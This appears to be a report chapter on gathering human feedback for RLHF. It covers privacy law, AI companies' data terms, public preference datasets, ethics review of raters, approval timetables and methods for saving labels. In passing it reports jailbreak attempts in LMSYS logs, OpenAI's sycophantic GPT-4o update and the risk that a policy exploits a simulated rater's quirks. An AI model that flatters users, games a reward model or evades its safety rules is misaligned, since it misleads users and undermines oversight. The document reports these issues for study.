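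In *AI*, its statement on the agreement, the privacy group noyb objects to "massive loopholes for AI". The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states, so a team planning a collection now should follow the existing rules.

Health data need more protection. Under the GDPR, legitimate interest alone is not enough to process them, and the usual route is explicit consent. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states also want to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards.

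In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not consumer chatbots that people ask about their health. A hospital usually needs patients' written authorization to share records for training a commercial model, unless it first removes identifying details. The student privacy law FERPA generally requires consent from a parent, or from an adult student, before a school discloses identifiable records. A contractor working for the school can receive them without consent but may use them only for the agreed job.

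A partner's data agreement can be stricter than the law. An agreement that allows conversations to be used to "improve the service" may let a team fix a hospital's chatbot but not train a reward model for other customers. Before the pilot starts, the two sides should settle whether the team may train on the conversations, whether the trained model may leave the hospital, who may read the text and what happens to the model when the agreement ends. Removing a conversation's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the conversation from a database. The partner may also require approval from an ethics board.

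### What AI companies' terms allow

The largest AI companies get much of their access to conversations through their terms of service. The table summarizes OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as they stood in 2026.

| Company | Consumer chats | Effect of rating a response | Business products |
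|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train models unless the user opts out | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | No training unless the organization opts in |
| Google | May train models while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, feedback still gives Google the last 24 hours of chats | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts |
| Anthropic | May train models if the user allows it | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | No training unless the customer sends feedback or otherwise allows it |

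All three companies offer a temporary or incognito mode and do not train their general models on those chats. Google cites legitimate interest as its legal basis in Europe for using chats to improve models, but asks for consent before using audio recordings.

Someone who has opted out of training at OpenAI may not realize that rating one answer makes the entire conversation available for training. Anthropic applies a similar exception to its business products, so an employee's thumbs down can release a work conversation. An organization with confidential data should tell its staff about this or ask whether it can turn the rating buttons off.

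Google also sends some chats to trained reviewers, who judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. This means reviewers can judge real requests that no user rated. Google disconnects these chats from users' accounts and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on EU users' conversations with its chatbot and on adults' public posts. It had earlier paused its plans after complaints from noyb. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised to honor all objection forms and not to train on private messages. Meta also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data.

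### The routes open to outsiders

These terms let a company learn from its own users, but they don't give anyone else access. Outside researchers have the following alternatives:

| Route | Size | Who takes part | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations in its original form | People who accepted public logging in return for free access to GPT models | How people react to current models |
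| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Visitors to a site for trying out language models | Ordinary, repeated use |
| Arena's released votes | Several sets, including 33,000 from 2023 and about 140,000 from 2025 | Volunteers who compare two anonymous models | Whether the chosen answer was correct or useful later |
| PRISM | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | What the same people would ask unprompted |
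| Community Alignment | Nearly 200,000 comparisons | More than 3,000 paid participants in five countries | How experts judge specialist answers |
| Partner hospital or school | Limited by the number of staff, patients or students | People at one institution | Whether the results hold elsewhere |
| Simulated users | Limited only by computing costs | Nobody | What real people want |

Why people use a site affects what their feedback means. Liu and colleagues found that in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a hard task. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the praised requests were the worst written, and many were attempts to get past a model's safety rules. A reward model trained on both sets of praise would get contradictory signals.

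Liu and colleagues' training results suggest that the prompts in these logs are more useful than users' reactions. They first trained a small Mistral model directly on users' approval and disapproval in WildChat, and its score on a test of hard requests rose from −19.0 to 11.7. They then ignored the feedback, picked WildChat conversations at random and had a stronger model write new answers. Training on those answers raised the score to 56.2. Much of that gain came from using the stronger model, but a team can do the same, or pay people to compare new responses written for the old prompts. Either approach also avoids relying on the logged responses, most of which come from models released in 2023.

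Arena's votes are already comparisons, so a team can fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to them directly. They suit a general chatbot better than a specialized one, because nobody checks whether a voter knows the subject.

Recruited panels can help researchers see whose preferences a reward model serves badly. PRISM links each person's ratings to a survey of their background and views, and Meta's Community Alignment does the same on a larger scale and in several languages. Community Alignment uses responses written to reflect different values, because ordinary models tend to give similar answers. Researchers can't use either panel to learn who would have stopped using a product, because the participants were paid to continue.

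A partnership with a hospital gives a team the right users, such as nurses asking about their own patients, and colleagues who can check the answers. But it is slow to arrange, and a single hospital's habits may shape the data. If its doctors all follow the same local guideline, the reward model may give lower scores to answers that are correct elsewhere. Comparisons from a second hospital with different practices would reveal this sooner than more comparisons from the first.

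Simulated users, like those in Williams and colleagues' manipulation experiments, are useful for finding faults in a system before anyone depends on it, but their feedback is cleaner than feedback from real users. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, the same model planted an error in an answer and wrote the complaint about it, so the complaint always pointed to the error. Given these complaints, a small model fixed 78% of the problems, compared with 53% when the complaints came from real conversations. The tasks also differed, so this gap is only a rough guide to the effect of cleaner feedback.

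The simulation was also weakest on open-ended work. People checked a sample of the planted errors and found that 92% of those in technical and other hard questions had spoiled the answer, compared with only 59% in creative writing. Simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for real ones on the tasks that most need human judgments.

### Whether this concentrates research in a few companies

If user feedback matters, the companies with the most users have a large advantage. At Meta's rate of heart reactions, a product with 10 million responses a day would collect 2,000 hearts in under five hours. A better model then attracts more users, who supply more feedback. Large companies also have an advantage when buying judgments, because data vendors favor large customers. Lambert writes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human data.

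The research is also hard for outsiders to check. Nam and colleagues could not share Google's logs, and Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their chart comparing predicted and actual rates of heart reactions. Liu and colleagues, who work at a university, used conversations with outdated models partly because no logs from newer ones were available.

User reactions are arguably a poor source of training labels, even for the companies that have them. The *CharacterFlywheel* team at Meta had a huge supply but still based its main reward on annotators' comparisons. A smaller team can buy comparisons too, and a narrow task may need only a few thousand. Public data also support a good deal of research on reward models. Malik and colleagues, for example, compared more than 100 reward models without access to a large company's users.

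AI companies also can't use some valuable conversations for training. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data, which may include specialist conversations at a hospital or law firm. A university that works with such an organization could study expert users whom large consumer products rarely identify.

These replies are convincing for research on how to train and test reward models. They don't help with questions about how people change over months of use, such as whether a flattering model keeps users longer or leaves them worse off. Answering those requires giving two groups of users different models and following everyone in both groups, including the people who leave. Researchers can't run that experiment on public logs, and a small pilot would take too long, so outsiders need a company willing to run it and publish the results.

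## Ethics review and its place in the timetable

Universities and hospitals usually require an ethics review board to clear research on people before it starts. Collecting judgments for RLHF sometimes counts as research on people, depending mainly on whether the team studies the raters or only the responses they rate. When a study needs review, the board may decide in only a week or two, but writing the application and preparing to start often take longer.

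### When a rater is a human subject

The main US regulations on research with people, known as the Common Rule, bind institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow them. According to *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), virtually all US universities apply the Common Rule to every study with human subjects, whoever pays for it.

The Common Rule applies only if the work is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and involves a human subject. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator does one of two things:

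- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyzes it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information.

Sending someone two responses to compare counts as interaction, which includes ordinary communication. The team then uses the answer to train a reward model, which seems to make every annotator a human subject. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that this reading overlooks the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. A comparison comes from the rater but is about the two responses, whereas a blood pressure reading in a drug trial is about the patient.

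They support this with an argument from symmetry. If a researcher and a crowdworker can do the same task, its classification should depend on the task and not on who does it. Either both are human subjects or both are part of the research team. Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for treating both as part of the team:

- Researchers who label their own data are clearly not experimenting on themselves.
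- Their labels help to build the tools of the research. They are not the evidence that the researchers analyze to reach general conclusions.
- If supplying information to a project made someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, which is absurd.

The argument fits a project like Stiennon and colleagues', in which paid labelers and researchers compared the same kind of summaries, but it is weaker when raters give their own opinions. Shmueli and colleagues point out that some labels depend on the worker's personality, culture or mood, and that workers' judgments about what counts as hate speech can reveal their politics. They quote University of Washington guidance that questions about what people think are usually about those people. On that reading, a rater asked "Which answer do you prefer?" could be a human subject, while one asked "Which answer gives the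 correct dose?" would not be. A team whose instructions define a good answer therefore has a better case that its raters are not human subjects than a team that asks for personal taste.

Review boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which said that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's board included any project that publishes its data and interacts with participants through surveys, interviews or assessments. The same collection of comparisons could therefore need no application at one university and a full set of forms at another. A team should describe its plan to its own board and get the answer in writing before anyone starts rating.

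Shmueli and colleagues looked at three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 papers that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of them mentioned ethics review or an exemption. Many of the others may not have needed review, so the count does not show how many broke the rules.

### Splitting a study in two

Suppose a team publishes its comparisons with an anonymous number for each rater but analyzes only the responses. On the narrow reading, it has no human subjects. Another team downloads the data and studies how the raters differ. It never interacts with them and has no identifiable private information, so it may not need review either. If one team had both collected the comparisons and studied the raters, it would have needed review.

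Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole and give a real example. Several teams published question-and-answer datasets with anonymized worker IDs. Other researchers then used the datasets to study the workers, and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. Anonymizing the data gives the workers some protection from misuse of the results, but the original teams could have collected it without any ethics board having to check how they treated the workers.

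The proposed amendment would add the word "releases" to the definition, after "uses, studies, analyzes". A team would then need approval before collecting data if it planned to publish the data and others could use it to study the raters. Later users of the anonymized data would not need approval unless they tried to identify people.

Under the amendment, a team could still split its own work into two applications and publish nothing in between. Kaushik and colleagues therefore suggest that boards assess related studies together. Researchers would then have to say in advance what questions they might ask of the data, which is difficult in machine learning because many questions arise only after the data exist.

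The loophole matters for RLHF because storing every vote with a rater number helps a team study disagreement but also creates this kind of dataset. Before collection begins, the team should tell the board about the rater numbers and any plan to publish them.

### Four common cases

Annotators who compare responses following written instructions are not human subjects by Kaushik and colleagues' test if the team analyzes only the responses. They become human subjects if the team also studies how they work. Yang and colleagues' comparison of rating methods, for example, is partly a study of the lawyers who used them. A private check for careless raters doesn't change the raters' status, because its purpose is to clean the data, not to produce general knowledge.

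Clinicians count as human subjects by this test when a study analyzes their disagreement. Jafari and colleagues, for example, reported how three psychiatrists applied the same scale differently, so those findings are about the psychiatrists. The risk to them is small, but in a study with three raters from one hospital, colleagues may be able to guess who gave the unusual scores, and that could affect the person's reputation.

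If researchers give patients a chatbot and study their reactions, the patients are human subjects under almost any definition. The chatbot's answers may also change what patients do, such as whether they take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. If the team only reads existing conversations, the patients' status depends on whether the conversations contain identifiable private information. Privacy law applies separately.

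In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed therapists rated 116 conversations between therapy chatbots and simulated patients. The paper states that the study needed no ethics approval because the therapists were coauthors and not outside participants. The conclusion is probably right, but the more likely reason is that the ratings were about the chatbots, so the therapists' status would have been the same if they had been paid contractors.

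Two parts of the study also test this reasoning. Both therapists rated 23 of the conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement, and they dropped two of the 11 therapy skills from the reward because agreement on them was low. The agreement scores were information about the raters, but the researchers used them only to improve the measuring tool. Later, a clinician who had not helped develop the system rated 20 conversations. This clinician was also judging the chatbots rather than being studied, although an ethics board that read the rules broadly might still have wanted an application. If the researchers had set out to learn how therapists differ, making the therapists coauthors would not have removed the need for review. Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers who experiment on themselves fit the definition of human subjects.

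### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

Research with human subjects goes through one of three routes. The full board discusses riskier studies at a meeting. Certain kinds of study that pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination, can get an expedited review from one or more experienced reviewers. Studies in listed low-risk categories are exempt from most of the regulations.

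One of these categories suits many rating projects. It covers adults who agree in advance to a harmless task and give written or spoken answers. It also requires either that the records not readily identify them or that disclosing their answers pose no reasonable risk of legal trouble or of harm to their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Clinicians comparing chatbot answers would often qualify. Patients receiving medical advice from an experimental chatbot are much less likely to qualify, because the advice might harm them.

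Researchers should not declare their own study exempt unless their institution has given them a procedure for doing so. Kaushik and colleagues go further and state that only a review board can certify an exemption, but guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services contradicts this. The regulations let investigators make the decision themselves, though the department recommends against leaving it to them alone because they have a conflict of interest.

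The guidance allows an institution to offer a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a researcher can complete and file, then start work immediately. It cites exemptions by a section number from an older version of the rule, so local policy is the safer guide. At the University of Virginia, an experienced member of the board's staff decides whether a study is exempt. Purdue University does not let investigators decide entirely on their own, but its policy allows for a decision tree that they fill in themselves.

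### Companies and other countries

Companies face less review because the Common Rule generally does not apply to those that take no federal research money and have not agreed to follow it. A company can also argue that it is improving a product rather than seeking general knowledge, though that argument is less convincing if it publishes the results. A university would ordinarily have to apply to its ethics board to run live tests like Meta's.

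Some companies have internal review committees, but these answer to the company. A company that works with a hospital may still need approval from the hospital's board, and US rules on testing medical devices can apply no matter who pays for the work.

Many other countries have modeled their regulations on the US ones, according to Shmueli and colleagues, but practice differs. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (2014) examined a Thai university's board, whose two panels each met once a month. The board exempted no studies in 45 months, so a team there could not have counted on the quick exemption that many US rating projects can use.

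In Europe, one protocol may need approval from several authorities. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (2020) tracked ethics approval for an observational study of brain injuries. The median wait was 114 days overall, 50 for a local board and 138 for a central one. The fastest approvals, in Serbia and Romania, took a day, and the slowest, at a center in the UK, took 535. A simple rating project should be easier to approve than a study of seriously injured hospital patients, but the range shows how much the wait depends on the country.

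Adding a second hospital to a study can mean a second ethics application. McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024) describe this burden in Irish health research in *IRB challenges in multisite studies*. To reduce this burden, the US has required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single review board since January 2020, under the current Common Rule (HHS, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2018).

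### How long review takes

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives review times for the university's medical campus, counted in days from submission. They cover new applications that received a final decision in the third quarter of 2026.

| Type of review | Applications | Median | Three-quarters finished within | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 9 | 22 days | 41 days | 109 days |
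| Expedited | 32 | 5 days | 11 days | 108 days |
| Exempt | 81 | 7 days | 17 days | 50 days |

Exempt applications took slightly longer than expedited ones, so an exemption may not save time at this stage. The full-board figures cover only nine cases, so one unusual study could change them considerably. Researchers also caused some of the delays. In one expedited case, the board waited a total of 101 days for their answers.

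Other institutions have been much slower. In an older sample of 277 applications to ten large boards of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, review took an average of 112 days. Exempt studies took about as long as those that needed full-board review, largely because a separate research committee also had to approve them.

*Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes the same problem in a study at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities. The research committees took most of the approval time, and the ethics boards added only two to four weeks. The median time for a facility's approval fell from 255 days to 94 between two phases of recruitment, mainly because the researchers hired someone experienced in ethics applications. A team should therefore ask its partner for a list of everyone who must approve the study, including committees for research, data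 security and contracts.

Researchers can also spend longer preparing an application than the board spends reviewing it. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (2013), 14 sites took an average of 45 days to submit the same study after receiving the documents. Approval took another 14 days, and the sites started 30 days after that. The sites in *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* spent a median of 60 days preparing their applications, then waited a median of 32 business days (about 45 calendar days) for approval. Both were health studies, and their applications were probably more complicated than one for comparing chatbot answers.

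### A worked timetable

Suppose a team wants 4,000 comparisons from clinicians, at five minutes each. That comes to

4,000 × 5 ÷ 60 = 333 hours

Ten clinicians giving four hours a week provide 40 hours a week, so the work takes 8.3 weeks, or about 58 days. If illness and busy shifts cut the average to three hours, it takes 11 weeks.

The team also needs a pilot in which two clinicians judge each of 300 pairs. The judging takes 50 hours, or about nine days, and the team might need five more days to study the results. The team then asks for approval to change the rating form.

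The table gives three versions of the schedule, in days. The first assumes an exempt study with a short application, a quick start and a change to the form that needs no further review. The second uses the 14 sites' preparation times and Boston University's medians, and assumes the change gets expedited review as quickly as a new application would. The third uses the genomic studies' preparation time and the Veterans Affairs average, and assumes the change takes as long to approve as the original study.

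| Step | Exempt study | Full-board study | Slow institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the application | 14 | 45 | 60 |
| Review | 7 | 22 | 112 |
| Preparing to start | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Pilot | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Approval of changes | 0 | 5 | 112 |
| Main collection | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Total | 100 | 174 | 386 |

In the exempt study, the clinicians' limited hours are the main constraint. Collection takes 58 of the 100 days and review takes 7. Doubling the number of clinicians would save 29 days in the main collection, about four times as much as eliminating the review.

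In the full-board study, writing the application and preparing to start together take 75 days, longer than the collection and nearly three times as long as the board's two decisions. The team can shorten this time by building the rating form and testing its software while the board reviews the application. The team should not recruit participants or begin the pilot until the board approves the study, and should avoid signing a fixed six-week contract with a data vendor before then.

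At the slow institution, the two reviews take 224 days, well over half the schedule. Adding clinicians would save little time. The best way to shorten the schedule is to get advance approval for the changes a pilot is likely to suggest, which could save 112 days.

In the full-board schedule, 116 days also pass before the main collection starts. A team that releases a new model every month will have produced three or four versions by then. If the approved protocol names only the version that existed when the team applied, either the clinicians will be rating an obsolete model or the team will have to ask for another change.

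### A protocol that covers successive models

A board approves what happens to participants, so a protocol can describe a range of models instead of a single version. For the clinicians, it might state that they will compare answers to medication questions from successive versions of one chatbot, without using the answers to treat anyone. The application can then set limits within which the team may change the model:

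- the purpose of the chatbot and the kinds of question it will answer
- the safety tests that every version must pass before a participant sees it
- the most time a participant will spend each week, and the most disturbing material they will see
- the wording of the rating form, with alternatives the team may choose after the pilot
- the information the team will keep about participants, what it may later study about them and what it will publish
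- the events that will make the team stop, such as a dangerous answer reaching a patient.

The protocol should also list changes that would go back to the board. These might include recruiting patients instead of clinicians, adding conversations about suicide, recording voices or publishing individual votes. If clinicians only read the answers, the list would not include replacing one model version with another that passes the same tests.

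A study needs stricter limits if patients act on the model's answers, because a new version can do well in standard tests and still give harmful advice, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did. An ethics board could reasonably ask to see test results for each new version before patients use it, or require the team to start with a few patients under supervision.

How much the team can change an exempt study without further review depends on the institution. The University of Arizona (2020) does not review minor changes to exempt research, such as clearer wording or new survey questions that fit the approved purpose. The University of Virginia requires researchers to report changes that would end an exemption. Federal regulations allow expedited review of minor changes to studies that are not exempt (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2026).

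The federal government plans to loosen these requirements. HHS says in its 2026 statement of regulatory priorities that it is considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexible review of very small protocol changes. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed-rule stage. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, reports that HHS had not provided the full wording of the new exemptions by early October. He adds that HHS acknowledges some studies would receive less oversight and institutions might apply the changes differently.

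The plan could help teams that release models often, but nobody can yet tell whether a new model version would count as a very small change. HHS's examples do not include Kaushik and colleagues' amendment on releasing data. A team applying now should use the existing rules.

### What review protects

Ethics boards check that a study keeps risks as low as it can, that its likely benefits justify those risks, that it selects participants fairly and that it protects their privacy. They also check consent. A patient may think that a chatbot offered by a hospital is part of normal care, or that refusing it will annoy the doctor. The consent process has to make clear that the chatbot is experimental and that the patient can refuse or stop without losing treatment.

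Raters can need protection too. In one project that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train a safer one. The researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language. Someone with the data could infer which workers were most inclined to use such language, or best at it. Clinicians who rate replies to messages about suicide or abuse face a similar problem, since the material may distress them and their answers may reveal their views.

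A board can require the team to describe such material before raters agree to take part, let them skip items without losing pay, limit how much they see in a day and give them access to support afterwards. Raters who do not count as human subjects are not guaranteed these safeguards, even if they read the same messages. Kaushik and colleagues argue that employment and workplace safety law should protect them, but many data workers are contractors with few of those protections. A team can adopt the same safeguards even if no board requires them.

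The complaint that ethics review delays research has some basis. Shmueli and colleagues note that critics find the process too bureaucratic for low-risk social science, but also report that glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974. A 112-day wait for a harmless rating task does little to protect the raters.

In a Boston University survey covering 92 studies decided in the first half of 2026, 91% of responses agreed that the review time was acceptable for the study. The ethics board ran the survey itself and asked only researchers whose applications had reached a decision, so the survey missed anyone who gave up during the process or never applied.

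## Getting more from fewer human labels

Teams ordinarily spend much of their labeling budget on comparisons whose outcome the reward model could already predict. A team with few raters can choose more informative comparisons, let an AI model label the easy ones, or replace most human judgments with an AI judge or a published reward model. Some of these methods have cut training labels by a factor of ten or more in experiments. The methods save far fewer of the labels a team needs for checking.

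### Asking about the pair that divides the ensemble

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a method developed at Google DeepMind. They used it to train a policy with 9 billion parameters, repeating these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. It draws every token at random from the five likeliest, so that the responses vary.
2. The reward model scores the responses. Alongside its usual output it has an ensemble of 100 small networks, each of which gives its own score. The networks start from different random values, so they tend to agree where the labels have taught them the same thing and to differ elsewhere.
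3. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, every network predicts the chance that a rater will prefer the first. The algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions vary most.
4. A rater chooses between the two responses.
5. After 64 choices, the algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy, and moves on to new prompts.

The third step is to find pairs of answers on which the networks disagree, which is different from finding pairs they all predict will be close. Suppose two answers to the ibuprofen question give the same warning in different words. All 100 networks may give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so a rater's choice would add little information. If only one answer gives a dose, half the networks might give that answer a 90% chance and the other half 10%. The average is still 50%, but the rater's choice shows which half predicted better.

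For each choice, the algorithm trains the policy on the pair that the rater saw and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, then does the latter for 64 further prompts that nobody judged. It also adds a small positive constant to every training signal. Without this constant, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At $5 a label, the comparisons would cost less than $100,000 instead of $1 million. They also predict that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF, but they extrapolated this from fitted curves, far beyond the 200,000 training prompts they had.

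The experiment replaced human raters with a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which made choices using the Bradley-Terry model. The same simulator scored the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would have appeared to improve. The tenfold saving is good evidence that the algorithm learns a fixed set of preferences quickly, but a trial with real raters could show a smaller saving.

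### Constant updates or weekly batches

Constant updating requires a steady supply of human labels and a model that can be updated as they arrive. A live product can provide both. If it asks 1,000 users a day to choose between two responses, it collects enough labels for about 15 updates daily, and all the labels apply to a recent version of the model.

Under the $500,000 contract worked out earlier, a data vendor delivers about 5,500 comparisons a week, enough for 86 updates. But the team has to choose all 5,500 pairs before it sees any answers, and many of them may provide nearly the same information. Constant updates are even harder to combine with a fixed research protocol. With 4,000 clinician comparisons, the method would produce more than 60 versions of the model, and the protocol may require each one to pass safety tests before a participant sees it.

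Teams that work in batches can still get part of the benefit. Asghari and colleagues also tried retraining after every 25,600 comparisons and using the new policy's responses for the next batch. This worked better than collecting all the comparisons on responses from the starting model. Retraining more often helps more, but each round requires training both the reward model and the policy from scratch.

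Updating a model on live users' choices carries a different risk, because a few dozen choices could change the model before anyone has tested it. Given OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a team would be wise to limit constant updating to a small group of users and test a version before releasing it to everyone else.

### How much the choice of pair matters

In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, constant updating with random pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF, so choosing pairs deliberately accounts for only part of the saving. Results from other experiments differ on how large that part is.

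*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection while updating policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in predicted reward. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help with one fragile 2-billion-parameter model. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection kept the scores steady. The study tested only one active selection rule, which did not use an ensemble.

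*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared several rules on the same set of about 60,000 prompts, with responses from 30 models and an AI judge in place of raters. It used each rule's pairs both to fine-tune a policy directly and to train a reward model. The table gives the gain in points over the same starting model.

| How the method chose the pair | Policy's average score | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 |
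|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A very small model against a large one, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both the policy and the reward model. With such pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full random set. Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than random selection and a reward model that was about as good. They treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

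The DeepMind result may be consistent with this one, because that algorithm chose uncertain pairs to ask about but also trained the policy on pairs with a large gap in scores. A team that fine-tunes directly on its comparisons should choose contrasting pairs. If it is training a reward model, it should also include some close pairs, as Gooding and Mansoor's results suggest.

Another approach, presented in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is to steer the policy toward kinds of response that earlier comparisons cover poorly. After three rounds, with a reward model supplying the judgments, the steered policy won 74.1% of comparisons on a narrow task, against 72.5% without the steering. Liu and colleagues add in their survey for statisticians that a team can choose who rates a pair of responses as well as which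 pair to rate. For example, a hospital could send drug questions to its pharmacist and questions about tone to any rater.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

An AI model can label every pair cheaply, and people can then correct the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those labels without knowing the right answers. GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one. The label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices if this gap is large and positive, but not if it is near zero or negative.

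When the gaps are sorted from largest to smallest, they form a curve that drops steeply, runs almost flat and then drops steeply again. The first bend, the "elbow", marks the end of the labels that are probably right, and the second, the "knee", marks the start of those that are often wrong. If the gap at the elbow is 2, for example, the method reverses labels with gaps below −2 without asking anyone, because they contradict the pattern so strongly. People judge pairs starting from −2, where the correct answer is less clear.

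The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable, leaving out many of those near the curve's knee. The researchers then draw a new curve and repeat the process. They ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to relabel the rest.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the dataset. On Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. An AI judge rated policies trained on the relabeled data slightly higher than ones trained on all the human labels. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers ran the same process with no human labels. Humans still had to label a fairly large number of comparisons, about 9,700 for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for the summaries.

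The experiment has a serious weakness in that Xu and colleagues altered the human labels before it began. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summary set. They then treated the altered labels as correct throughout, and used them as the "human" labels too. The aim was to remove annotators' mistakes, and a policy trained on the altered labels did score higher. But the change also removed many choices that are hard for a reward model to predict, which are the cases the method is supposed to send to people. Accuracy near 90% is above the roughly 84% that single labels usually allow. With real raters, the method would probably need a larger share of human labels.

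This method can also miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o always picks the longer answer, the reward model learns to favor longer answers too, and the mistaken labels get large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues had people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from the confident end of the curve. A team should check more of these pairs and choose them at random.

Unlike constant updating, labeling in batches suits experts. Using several batches beat using a single one by up to 4.2 points, but dividing the work further brought no clear benefit, so two or three batches are enough.

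### Using human labels to correct or guide an AI labeler

Adding a few human labels to a large AI-labeled set does not remove the AI's bias. Suppose an AI model labels 50,000 pairs of responses and picks the one with a disclaimer in 70% of them. If people label another 1,000 pairs and pick the one with a disclaimer in 60%, the rate in the combined data is still 69.8%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. The AI also labels the 1,000 pairs that people judged. If it prefers the disclaimer in 72% of them, it is 12 points too high, and the corrected figure for the large set is 70 − 12 = 58%. Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the training loss:

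corrected loss = loss on the AI-labeled set − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the human-judged pairs)

When a different model wrote the responses that people judged, one method gives more weight to the pairs that the current model is likely to write. It did better than simple mixing in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, though some of these tests used a model in place of people.

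The correction saves labels only if the AI usually agrees with people. In the disclaimer example, if the AI matches the raters on 75% of pairs, the corrected figure is about as uncertain as one based on the 1,000 human labels alone. If it matches them on 85%, the corrected figure is about as precise as one based on 1,800 human labels. This calculation applies to estimating a single percentage, so it is only a rough guide to training.

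Human labels can also serve as examples for an AI labeler. *Skywork-Reward-V2* showed its AI labeler pairs that people had already judged and that were similar to the one being labeled. In an early test, filtering public data with AI labels alone raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Adding the human examples increased the total gain to 1.0 points, and having people do the filtering increased it to 2.3.

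The quality of human labels also made a large difference. Labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. They added 3.2 points when annotators also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and AI tools, but had to make the final decision themselves. A team with a small budget may therefore gain more by giving its raters better information than by buying more labels.

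### How well AI judges match experts

Pure AI feedback works much better on some tasks than on others. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels beat the starting model on 59.2% of summaries, close to the 60.2% achieved with human labels. On the HH-RLHF conversations, it won only 49.2% of the time, against 55.7% with human labels.

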